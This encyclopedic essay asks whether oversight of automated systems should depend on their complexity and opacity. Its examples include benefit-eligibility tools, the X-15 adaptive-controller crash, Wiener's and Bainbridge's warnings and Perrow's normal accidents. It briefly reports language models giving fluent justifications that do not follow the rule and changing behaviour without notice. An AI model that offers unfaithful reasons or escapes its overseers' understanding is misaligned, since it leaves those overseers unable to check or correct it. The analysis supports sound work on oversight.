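# Should oversight of automated systems vary with their complexity and opacity?

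## What would it mean for oversight to depend on complexity and opacity?

An automated system is a machine or program, such as a lift, autopilot, credit score or chatbot, that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Oversight means checking and correcting such a system through approval before use, testing, supervision in use, audit, and liability afterwards. Engineers, regulators and lawyers disagree about what should make oversight stricter. Some hold that a system nobody can fully test or understand needs closer control than a simple one doing the same job. Others hold that only the possible harm counts, so a short program that can cut off someone's income deserves as much scrutiny as an intricate one that can do the same. The dispute has become more important as governments and companies have moved decisions from rules that people wrote to systems that derive their behaviour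 from data.

### One decision, four systems

One example is the decision on whether a household qualifies for food assistance. In the United States, the main programme is the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which pays monthly benefits to low-income households. Eligibility depends on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status, according to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025). In California, a state manual translates the law into detailed administrative rules, and the county must send each applicant a notice giving the legal basis for its decision. This notice is often the only justification the public sees. Hypothetically, the county could use any of four systems to make the decision.

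The simplest automated system is a table of written rules, such as a rule to refuse any household of three that earns more than a set amount. This is a rule-based system, one whose behaviour follows from instructions that people wrote. An official can compare the table with the manual line by line and trace any refusal to the row that produced it. Even substantial legislation can be written this way. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) recounts how Marek Sergot and colleagues coded the British Nationality Act as a logic program in 1986. However, the official cannot tell from the table whether a clerk typed in the right wage.

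A regression with a few weights attaches a number to each fact about the applicant, adds the numbers up and converts the total into a probability. It is a learning system because its weights are derived from data on past cases. Austria's public employment service built a readable model of this kind to sort job seekers, and *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs it from its documentation. People with a better than 66% chance of finding at least three months' work within seven months were to get less support, as were people with less than a 25% chance of six months' work within two years, whom the agency planned to pass to an outside institution. The expensive programmes would go to everyone in between. In the illustrative version of the model, being female lowered the score by 0.14, and a variable for care obligations applied only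 to women. Anyone with the list of weights can recompute a score by hand and dispute whether a given weight should be included. Whether 0.14 is the correct figure is harder to settle, because that depends on the employment records, not the formula.

A neural network is also a formula fitted to data, but it passes the inputs through layers of small calculations with thousands to billions of adjustable weights. The official can obtain every weight and still find none that stands for "student" or "income limit". Researchers have tools for looking inside networks, though how much these help an overseer is disputed. Otherwise the official has to test the network from outside by running old cases with known answers, comparing error rates between groups, and changing one fact to see whether the result flips. If the county freezes the network, meaning that training stops before use, the test results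 stay valid as long as the applicants and the rules stay much the same.

The last version is an agent built on a language model, which is a large neural network trained on text. An agent is a program that lets the model choose successive steps towards a goal, such as opening a pay stub, querying a wage database or drafting the notice. The official can read the log of those steps and the reasons the model wrote down. Those reasons are weaker evidence than they look, since Simpson and colleagues found models producing fluent legal justifications that did not follow the structure of the rule. Their test questions had nested exceptions, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, the model Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 such questions about an invented spacecraft law. It got none of the other seven right in ten more attempts at each.

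By April, under the same name, the model missed only one of the 68. Another model, GPT-5.4, rose from 96.6% to 100% on a set of insurance questions with the same prompt and no new version number. That second change amounts to two answers out of 58 and could be luck, but the first is much harder to attribute to chance. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which is developing a rule engine for this kind of decision, so they have an interest in the comparison. Still, the drift is a problem for an overseer whoever reports it. An official who approved the model in March had approved something that behaved differently a month later, and although this change was an improvement, the next one might not be.

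Real SNAP offices use such software to flag doubtful cases for staff. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have bought these systems, and officials there insist that caseworkers still decide, as Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. Michigan has not disclosed how often its tool flags a case wrongly. States have a strong motive to use these tools, because from October 2027 those with payment error rates of 6% or more must pay part of the benefits themselves.

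Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated two ways of choosing which cases staff should double-check. A machine-learned risk score ranks cases by their probability of error but does not show where in the file the error is. A language model can point to a specific discrepancy, such as one between a pay stub and the wage on record, but it misses a job that the applicant never mentioned. Under the main assumptions, review by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the two methods. The simulation assumes that the language model catches 80% of the errors visible in the file and that 80% of its flags are right, so the result is better evidence of why a state would want the more complex tool than of how well the tool would perform. It also gives an estimate of how much money a state would forgo under an oversight rule that excluded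 such a tool.

### Why size defeats testing

Exhaustive testing means checking a system's response to every possible combination of inputs and internal states. If the benefits decision depends on ten yes/no questions, there are 2^10, or 1,024, cases, and a computer can run them all in an instant. Each further question doubles the number. Sixty questions give 2^60 cases, about 1.15 × 10^18, which would take about 36,500 years to test at a million per second. Memory increases the number of cases just as inputs do. Testing every combination of forty yes/no inputs takes about thirteen days at the same speed, but if the program also carries over twenty yes/no facts from earlier cases, there are again 2^60 combinations to test.

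In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described a machine at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. Testing this one component on all 2^54 pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that nobody can convincingly show such a mechanism to be correct while treating it as a black box, and that the only hope is to use knowledge of its structure.

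The benefits case supports his point. Suppose an applicant qualifies only if sixty conditions all hold. An official who knows that the program is a plain list of required conditions needs only 61 tests: one in which every condition holds, and one for each condition failing alone. A regression on sixty yes/no facts also needs only 61 well-chosen tests, because 61 scores are enough to work out its sixty weights and a constant. There is no general shortcut of this kind for a neural network with the same sixty inputs, since any group of inputs may combine in a way that no other test reveals. All three systems have 2^60 possible cases, but they differ in how their inputs interact. Complexity here therefore means how many parts, states and interactions determine what a system does, and how far these exceed what people can test or trace.

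A system too big to test exhaustively can still be tested usefully. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied software failures between 1999 and 2004 and found that most depended on one or two factors, and nearly all on no more than six. If so, it is enough to test every combination of a few factors at a time, as NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* explains. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Testing* gives the example of a device with 34 on-off switches, which has 1.7 × 10^10 possible settings. Only 33 tests are needed to cover every combination of settings for any three switches, and 85 for any four. NIST concedes that the method guarantees nothing. It also relies on a pattern found in software that people wrote, and a trained network may not follow that pattern, because every input can affect every output.

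A complex tool can also produce something simple. Some agencies and researchers have tried using language models to turn benefit policy into ordinary program code, which people review before anyone relies on it. The models do this better when the policy logic is simple, according to Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*. The language model never processes an applicant's case, and the official still has a table of rules to read.

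### Opaque to whom?

Opacity is the degree to which a given person cannot find out why a system produced an output. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of it: secrecy by a company or state, lack of technical expertise, and the way machine-learning algorithms work at the scale needed to make them useful.

Each source of opacity needs a different remedy. If a supplier treats its rule table as a trade secret, the county cannot inspect it, and disclosure would fix that. An applicant who has never studied statistics cannot interpret a published regression, but the agency's statistician can, so the applicant needs an adviser. Neither disclosure nor expertise is enough for a large neural network, because even the people who built it cannot explain a particular output. A law that only requires companies to publish their code would therefore help most with the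 systems that are inherently easiest to understand.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) build on Burrell by distinguishing opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when someone could follow any single step but there are far too many to follow them all, or when its makers retrain it every few weeks, before any reviewer can finish. It is opaque in principle when no human could understand it, for instance because it rewrites its own program as it runs and nobody can establish afterwards which code was running. Wood and Rebera accept that small learned models may be transparent, but they class virtually all systems trained on large datasets as opaque in both ways. That is a strong claim, and better tools for looking inside networks could weaken it.

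### Properties that come apart

Complexity, opacity and adaptiveness need not occur together, although people often speak of "complex, opaque, adaptive" systems as though they did. A twenty-line program that a company keeps secret is simple but opaque to everyone outside the company. The Austrian employment service at first released neither its data nor a description of its model. It later supplied the weights on request, which made the model far less opaque without changing the weights. A benefits code of several thousand published rules is complex without being opaque in the same way. An official can trace any one refusal through it, but nobody can foresee how all the rules will interact.

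An adaptive system changes its own behaviour while in use, so a frozen neural network is not adaptive, however opaque it is. An adaptive system can also be easy to understand. For example, a county might adopt a rule that raises the share of cases sent for manual review by one percentage point whenever last month's error rate exceeded 6%. The language models that shifted between March and April are harder to classify. If the supplier altered them, they were not strictly adaptive, but a county that received no notice would have the same problem as with an adaptive system, because its test results would no longer describe the system in use.

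In a tightly coupled design, a fault spreads quickly and leaves little time or slack to intervene. Coupling depends as much on the arrangement around a program as on the program itself. If a refusal of benefits waits ten days on a caseworker's desk, someone may catch a mistake, but if it stops the payment overnight and passes automatically to the housing and school-meals offices, the household loses three kinds of help before anyone has looked at the file. Wood and Rebera give a military example in which an opaque image recogniser wrongly marks an unarmed person as a threat. If an operator must check the footage before anything happens, the error ends there, but if the same recogniser, no less opaque, directs an autonomous weapon, there may be nobody able to stop the attack.

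An unexpected failure is a harmful outcome that the designers' analysis and tests had not identified as possible. Most errors are not of this kind. For example, a state that knows one flag in five is false, as in Chohlas-Wood's simulation, can hire staff to deal with the false ones. But if the tool began to flag every household that earns cash tips, and nobody had foreseen this, the failure would be unexpected. Rule tables can also fail unexpectedly, when two exceptions that are each correct combine to refuse someone who is entitled. Whether complex systems fail this way more often is an empirical question.

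### Four answers

Complexity-based oversight is stricter for systems that are more complex, opaque or changeable. The network and the agent would face heavier demands than the rule table, even though all three decide the same claim.

Under consequence-based oversight, strictness depends on the harm a system could do in its use, whatever the technique. All four versions would face the same demands, because a wrong refusal costs the household the same groceries. (A law may still have to say which programs it covers, and legal definitions of AI differ on whether a rule table counts.)

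A third answer combines the two. Stapp (2018), in *Whither Algorithmic Accountability?*, sketched an early version as a grid of the algorithm's complexity against the decision's importance. Unimportant decisions would need no new rules, however complex the algorithm. Important decisions by simple algorithms might call for some explanation, and important decisions by complex ones might require error analysis or proof that the operator had followed a regular procedure.

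The remaining answer is to base oversight on capability, meaning what a system can do, whether or not anyone has yet used it that way. This applies mainly to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. The model inside the benefits agent might also be able to find security holes in the county's network, and a review of only its benefit decisions would not reveal that.

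## How did automation move from fixed rules to systems that learn?

Automatic control is much older than computing. *From Conventional to Intelligent Control*, a short history of the field, begins with a water clock that the Greek inventor Ktesibios built in Alexandria around the third century BC. How much an overseer can find out about a machine before switching it on has changed several times since then, and not always for the worse.

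### Governors, relays and three-term controllers

James Watt's flyball governor, from the late eighteenth century, kept a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turned a spindle carrying two weighted arms. When the engine ran too fast, the weights swung outwards and a linkage partly closed the steam valve. When it ran too slowly, the weights dropped and the valve opened. Anyone could see how this worked, but some governors made the engine speed up and slow down endlessly because each correction went too far and required another. Nobody could tell from the parts which governors would do this.

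James Clerk Maxwell showed how to tell in *On Governors* (1868). He wrote equations for a small departure from the steady speed, x, and asked whether it would die away. In a fairly simple case the equation has the form

x''' + a x'' + b x' + c x = 0

where the dashes mark successive rates of change, and a, b and c depend on the masses, the friction and the strength of the linkage. The departure dies away only if a, b and c are all positive and ab is greater than c. With a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4 the engine settles, since 6 is greater than 4. If the builder strengthens the correction until c = 8, the same engine swings more and more widely. An engineer could now discover this on paper before raising steam. The calculation holds only for small disturbances, though, and only if the engineer has the masses and the friction right.

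The same kind of analysis applies to the three-term, or PID (proportional, integral and derivative), controller, which Nicolas Minorsky described in 1922 in a study of ship steering and which is still used in much of industry. Its output is P × (the error now) + I × (the error accumulated so far) + D × (the rate at which the error is changing). In 1942 John Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols published a method for choosing P, I and D. The engineer switches off the I and D terms and raises P until the process just keeps oscillating, which is the edge of instability. The engineer then sets P to about 0.6 of that value, works out I and D from the timing of the oscillation, and leaves all three fixed.

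Relays handled yes-or-no decisions. A relay is a switch that an electric current opens or closes. Two contacts in series pass current only if both are closed, and two in parallel pass it if either is, so an inspector could trace on the wiring diagram what would start a motor. In 1969, programmable logic controllers began to replace racks of relays in car factories. These are small, rugged computers that read their sensors, work through a program and set their outputs many times a second. Their makers kept the old diagrams as a programming language so that electricians could read the programs. But software made timers, counters and memory almost free, so the number of states to test grew quickly. Safety standards for programmable electronics came later, partly in response.

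### The X-15 accident

A controller with fixed settings suits a machine that always behaves in much the same way. The X-15, an American rocket plane that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968, responded differently as the air thinned. A small movement of its tail surfaces turned it sharply in thick air but did almost nothing near the top of its climb. Aircraft engineers usually work out settings for a range of flight conditions and have the controller switch between them, but this requires knowing the aerodynamics in advance.

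The third X-15 carried an adaptive controller instead, the Honeywell MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how it worked. The pilot's stick set a desired rate of rotation, and the controller compared this with the actual rate and moved the tail surfaces in proportion to the difference. The gain determined how strongly it responded. A separate circuit raised the gain until the system began to oscillate slightly, then held it where the oscillation stayed below a preset size. In effect, the MH-96 continuously repeated Ziegler and Nichols's search for the gain at which oscillation begins, but did so in flight.

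NASA considered it an advantage that designers needed no accurate prior knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. But this design also meant that nobody could read the gain at a given moment off a drawing, so engineers relied on trials. They flew a similar system in an F-101 jet, then connected the real electronics to a ground simulator with a full-size copy of the X-15's controls. The simulator revealed a fault that had not appeared in the F-101. Because the X-15's control system had more slack, the gain could drift too high while nothing moved and then shake the pilot's stick. Engineers fixed this before the first flight in December 1961, and the system had met its whole specification after seven acceptance flights.

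Over 65 flights, NASA found the adaptive controller highly reliable, and better than the fixed-gain controllers of the other two aircraft for flights out of the atmosphere. However, its gain was not at the intended value most of the time, though this usually had no consequence. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and the pitch corrections had used up their full range of movement.

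On 15 November 1967 a B-52 bomber released the aircraft, flown by Major Michael Adams, at 45,000 feet. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the next five minutes. One minute after release, the motor of an experimental probe in the right wingtip began to arc, disturbing the electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported that the warning lights for his flight computer and instruments had come on. He then rocked the wings for an experiment and banked further than planned, and the nose began to drift to the right. At 10:32:28 he reported losing the automatic damping in pitch and roll. Ground control was receiving erratic telemetry, and a colleague had warned that the pilot was having trouble, but the flight controller told Adams he was "looking real good".

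At 10:33:05 Adams took direct control of the small rockets that steered the aircraft in thin air. He should have disengaged the MH-96 at the same time but apparently forgot. His main attitude instrument was in a mode that pilots used only occasionally, and his inputs were consistent with reading it as if it were in the normal mode. He radioed that the aircraft felt "squirrelly" and, 22 seconds later, that he was in a spin. Ground control's next instruction was about his experiment and camera.

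The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, upside down and diving at 45 degrees. NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV* attributes the recovery to some combination of Adams's technique and the aircraft's natural stability. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a self-sustaining oscillation and drove the tail surfaces back and forth between their limits at their full speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams was killed.

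Barshi and colleagues conclude that this oscillation destroyed the aircraft and that disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented it. They do not treat the controller as the root of the accident. Managers had not required environmental tests of the probe because they did not classify it as critical to flight, and ground control could very likely have saved Adams by aborting when the warnings appeared. The reconstruction showed no evidence that spatial disorientation, to which earlier accounts suggested Adams was prone, affected the climb or the experiments.

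This case offers evidence for both sides of the argument about complexity. The self-adjusting controller turned a recovered spin into a fatal dive, but engineers already knew that it tended to oscillate near maximum gain. They had not foreseen how a badly insulated experiment could lead to that failure, through a confusing display and a pilot with too much to do. Testing the probe, or a firm rule to abort on a computer warning, would probably have saved the flight, and neither required a better understanding of the adaptive circuit. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Few such vehicles had carried crew, so one accident is a poor guide to how dangerous they are.

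To test whether better theory could have prevented the accident, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, rebuilt the aircraft and the MH-96 in simulation in 2008. They represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface and reproduced the drift, the spin and the oscillation. A modern adaptive controller with a mathematical proof of stability recovered from the same fault. They infer that with such a controller every X-15 flight would have ended safely. That inference goes well beyond the simulation, which did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin and left out the misread instrument.

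A stability proof covers only the aircraft described in its equations, so a controller with a valid proof could still fail when the real machine had fast vibrations that the model omitted. Hovakimyan's *L1 adaptive control* dates the first general stability proofs to the 1970s and 1980s and the discovery of new instabilities to the early 1980s. NASA still draws on adaptive control in its Space Launch System rocket, which borrows from the X-15's controller, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

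### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Even today, adaptive control usually means that a machine re-estimates a few numbers in equations that people wrote. Programs that learned to play games were already doing something more open-ended in the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote one for checkers (draughts). It scored each position by adding up features such as the number of pieces, and changed the weights of those features according to how games turned out. It also memorised positions. Samuel's *Some Studies In Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) reports that memorising helped most in openings and endings. In the middle game, the program could find several winning lines but had no way to favour the shortest until Samuel added a rule that did so.

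Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, saw a warning in programs that learned to play games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the person who wrote them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) conceded that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but he worried that they would understand it too late. If a machine acts faster than its operators can work out what it is doing, they can't criticize its actions until the damage is done. To stop a machine, operators need information as well as a switch. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because the limbs send back no sense of their position.

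He concluded that people's understanding of a machine should develop in step with its performance, and that where they cannot intervene in time, they had better be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want. For example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner by making unsaleable bottles, and a machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival.

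Samuel answered in the same journal that September. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage collected in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that it has no will, that it puts out only what someone has put in, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from rules the programmer specified. Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still judged Wiener's fears largely unjustified, and called his later concern an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation".

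The two men were partly answering different questions. Samuel was right about where a program's behaviour comes from, and his point matters for liability because it keeps the programmer answerable. But a result can follow strictly from a program's rules and still surprise the person who wrote them, as Samuel's own program did each time it beat him. Wiener's evidence was thin, since a machine that wins at checkers has not escaped human control, and Samuel could always switch his off. Wiener's argument about speed has held up better. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, fifty years after Wiener's article, when trading programs working faster than anyone could supervise helped to send American share prices into a sudden plunge.

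### What automation left for people to do

By then computers had moved into factories. In 1959 a Texaco refinery in Texas let one adjust the targets of its ordinary controllers, so operators could fall back on the old equipment if it failed. In 1962 the British company ICI went further and had a computer work the valves of a chemical plant directly. Engineers checked such systems by testing the program against known plant behaviour and by keeping a person in the control room. (Software errors could also kill, as the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine showed in the 1980s.)

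The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge thought that the person in the control room was a much weaker safeguard than designers assumed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argues that designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that they could not work out how to automate. The main one is taking over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job is hardest.

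The operator is then badly prepared to take over. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator may make the process oscillate, as a beginner would. Operators learn how a plant behaves by running it, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those on manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour early to learn it, but someone who must take over from a computer in an emergency does not have that time.

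Operators also find it hard to monitor an automated system. Laboratory studies from 1950 onwards found that when little happens on a display, even motivated people can watch it closely for only about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display for them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write a log does not help much, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed the computer because it decides faster and considers more factors than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

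Bainbridge also noticed that a good automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". NASA had reported that pilots generally did not notice failures in the MH-96's electronics, partly because the gain adjusted to make up for them, and had listed this under reliability. Pilots liked the automatic corrections but were uneasy at losing familiar cues, such as the change in balance that normally confirms the landing gear is down.

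She suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. When they have to check the computer's decisions in detail, it should use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. If a failure would take only seconds, she argued, the response must be automatic and reliable. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, because they get so little practice.

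The paper is a review and an argument, and not all of its evidence counts against automation. In one pair of experiments, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. A preliminary survey of control rooms linked lower stress to complex processes, as well as to clear information and good controllability. So process complexity did not by itself make the operator's position worse.

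Later reviews have mostly agreed with Bainbridge, and Strauch describes the problems as still unresolved in *Ironies of Automation*. These problems now also affect people who never had the skill to begin with. Janssen, Donker and colleagues point out in *History and future of human-automation interaction* that ordinary drivers now supervise partly automated cars without a professional operator's training. The evidence they cite suggests that drivers with more assistance spend more time on other tasks and respond more slowly to alerts. The blog series *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to office staff who monitor AI agents.

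### From written expertise to learned weights

While control engineers were putting computers into plants, AI researchers were trying to write down what experts know. MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised on serious infections using several hundred rules. Under a typical rule, there was fairly strong evidence for a particular organism if the infection was in the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile site, and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut. A doctor could ask why MYCIN had requested a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and the program would display the rules involved.

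Reading MYCIN's rules did not show whether its advice was good, so the researchers tested the advice separately. In a 1979 trial, eight specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis cases without knowing who had proposed them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for those proposed by five Stanford faculty members. Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine care.

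From 1980, the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used a rule-based system called XCON to turn customers' orders into complete working machines. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. They found that people were having increasing difficulty modifying the system, although anyone could still read a single rule.

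Systems that learn from examples don't need people to write their rules. In a neural network, training starts from arbitrary weights. A procedure called backpropagation compares the output with the right answer, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly to reduce it. Repeating this over many examples produces the finished network. Deep learning is the same method with many layers. It became the dominant approach to image recognition after 2012, when a deep network entered a competition to name the objects in photographs. All five of its guesses were wrong 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

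Those percentages come from testing the network on photographs that were not used in training, which is still the basic check on a learning system. Before switching the system on, an overseer can know roughly how often it will be wrong on similar pictures. In that respect, the overseer knows more than XCON's maintainers knew about their next rule change. But the overseer cannot tell which pictures the system will get wrong, or whether next year's pictures will be similar enough for the estimate to hold.

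Even that check is weaker for language-model agents. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further on human judgements and on tasks with checkable results, and finally connect it to tools such as a browser or a database. They test it with sets of questions, simulated jobs and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. But an agent can take a different series of actions every time, whereas an image classifier only gives a label, so a sample of an agent's past jobs is less representative of the next one. Janssen and colleagues made a similar point about robots and cars in 2019. Closed factory systems and early expert systems needed relatively little testing because their designers could assume that nothing outside a known list would happen.

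### Are there really stages?

The best-known account of this history as a sequence comes from John Launchbury of DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, who described "three waves" of AI in 2017. The first was handcrafted knowledge, as in expert systems. The second was statistical learning, which he considered impressive on average but unreliable in individual cases. The third, still to come, would be contextual adaptation, in which systems build models to explain what they observe.

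The distinction between the first two waves is useful for deciding how to check a system, because an overseer can read the rules of a first-wave system but measures the error rates of a second-wave one. It works less well as history, since Samuel's program was learning and the MH-96 was adjusting itself in flight a decade or more before MYCIN. Mendon-Plasek, in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, finds that researchers in the early 1950s were already justifying machine learning by its capacity for originality. They valued this quality, which alarmed Wiener, because they wanted machines that could cope with situations nobody had foreseen.

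The third wave has not arrived in the form Launchbury described either. Language models handle context far better than he expected of second-wave systems, but they were built with more statistical learning, and their written reasons are still not dependable explanations.

Flemisch and colleagues argue that engineers adopted fully deterministic behaviour as a goal only around the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. For some 5,000 years before that, people had travelled and fought with horses, using reins, training and trust to manage an animal they could never fully predict. The comparison has limits, because a fault in a program is present in every copy, while one horse can bolt without the others doing so. Still, people can usefully oversee something they cannot fully predict, as they did with horses.

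New systems also contain old techniques. A refinery may use a learned model to choose its temperature targets, PID loops to hold them, and a relay to cut the power if the pressure climbs too high. The benefits agent looks up wages through ordinary database code. An inspector can read the relay diagram, calculate the stability of the loops and measure the model's error rate, so the label "AI system" is a poor guide to which checks to demand. The date of a technique is also a poor guide, because the MH-96 changed in use in 1961, while a frozen neural network made in 2026 does not.

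## Are failures of complex systems harder to foresee?

An inspector can check a refinery's relays, control loops and learned model one by one and still not know how they will behave together. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems nobody could know this. He called the resulting disasters "normal", meaning unavoidable rather than frequent.

### Interaction and coupling

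Perrow placed systems on two scales, one from linear to complex interaction and the other from loose to tight coupling. On an assembly line, where interaction is linear, a fault at one station affects the next in a known order. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has connections outside the normal sequence, so a late fault can disturb an early stage. Shared parts, feedback loops and instruments that measure conditions indirectly also make interaction more complex.

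Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* gives an example of each combination. An assembly line is linear and loosely coupled, so a stoppage doesn't need an immediate fix. A dam is linear and tightly coupled, so engineers understand a crack but may be unable to stop the water. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can replace an absent lecturer or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled. He thought such plants were prone to "system accidents", in which several small failures interact in a way nobody anticipated, then spread before anyone understands them.

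He gave several reasons why designers cannot remove this risk. No part, procedure or operator is perfect, and failures can combine in so many ways that engineers cannot test most of them. A plant with 1,000 valves has 499,500 possible pairs of faulty valves, about 166 million sets of three and 41 billion sets of four. Backups help against single failures, but each one adds parts that can interact with the rest. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

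Perrow also argued that tight coupling requires fast, centralised responses, while complexity requires operators on the spot who are free to work out what is happening. He doubted that an organisation could provide both. He therefore recommended abandoning systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, shrinking them, or redesigning them to be simpler and more loosely coupled. These remedies differ from stricter inspection, which would still depend on finding the fatal combination of failures, and an inspector would have no better chance of that than the designers.

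### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the accident on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he traces the probable start to a faulty valve that let water into the equipment for purifying the plant's feedwater. The main feedwater pumps stopped and the turbine shut down. Emergency pumps started automatically, but someone had left two valves closed after a routine test, so their water did not reach the steam generators. Without it, generators of this design could boil dry in two or three minutes.

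With too little heat leaving the reactor, its pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as intended. The valve then stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room indicated that the valve was closed, but the light was connected only to the signal to close the valve. The company had installed this light after an earlier failure of the same valve.

The operators now had readings that seemed to contradict each other. Pressure in the core was falling, but the water level was rising in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure. No instrument measured the water level in the core itself. The operators had learned never to let the pressuriser fill completely, so they cut back the flow of emergency water. Steam formed in the core and the fuel began to overheat. So many alarms were going off that the operators had to silence some, and at one point the computer's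 printout was an hour and a half behind. About two hours into the accident, a new arrival worked out what was wrong. More than half of the core melted, but the containment building held.

Perrow counted four failures: the purifying equipment, the closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading light. Three of these had happened before, and the operators could easily have dealt with any one alone.

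However, some people had foreseen this kind of accident. In September 1977 the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at only 9% of its capacity, and the operators found the stuck valve in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, wrote a memo proposing a warning to other plants, but the memo was still circulating inside the company 19 months later. Separately, Carlyle Michelson of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility that was considering buying a similar reactor, had written an analysis of how operators might be misled in this way. The regulator received it in November 1977.

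Perrow replied that such warnings stand out only after an accident. American nuclear plants were sending the regulator about 2,000 incident reports a year, and no operator could remember them all. Even the corrected instructions, which told operators to keep the pumps running, proved dangerous at another plant a few months later. These are good reasons why people missed the warnings, but Michelson wrote his analysis before the accident at Three Mile Island, without the benefit of hindsight. His analysis is evidence that someone could foresee the main sequence of events, even if nobody could predict which valve would fail or on what day.

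Perrow also expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years. The term "near accident" is too vague to judge whether that forecast was right, but no American commercial reactor has melted down since.

### Organisations with good records

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's argument, including aircraft carriers and American air traffic control. These "high-reliability organisations" did dangerous work for years with few accidents. Their staff looked for small failures, distrusted simple explanations and deferred to whoever knew most about a problem. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing, and at least three people controlled the setting of the cables that stop incoming aircraft.

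Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, question how far these findings apply elsewhere. The original researchers chose organisations for their good records, so they could not tell whether organisations with bad records followed the same practices. The organisations they chose also had unusual advantages. Their technology changed slowly, and La Porte and a colleague wrote that these organisations knew "almost everything technical about what they are doing". In peacetime an aircraft carrier can delay flights in bad weather, whereas a business loses money when it stops. An office whose language model changes between March and April lacks the stable technology these practices depended on.

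The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. That record seemed to support the high-reliability researchers, so Sagan looked for near misses and asked which theory explained them better. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm was linked to one at an airfield in Wisconsin, where bad wiring instead triggered the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

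Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained such events better. He found that safety devices could create new dangers, and that rivalries between units kept people from learning from mistakes. But Leveson and colleagues point out that the same record can be attributed to luck or to strong defences. Near misses are evidence of unexpected interactions, but we can't tell from them how likely the last defence was to fail.

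### Leveson's objections

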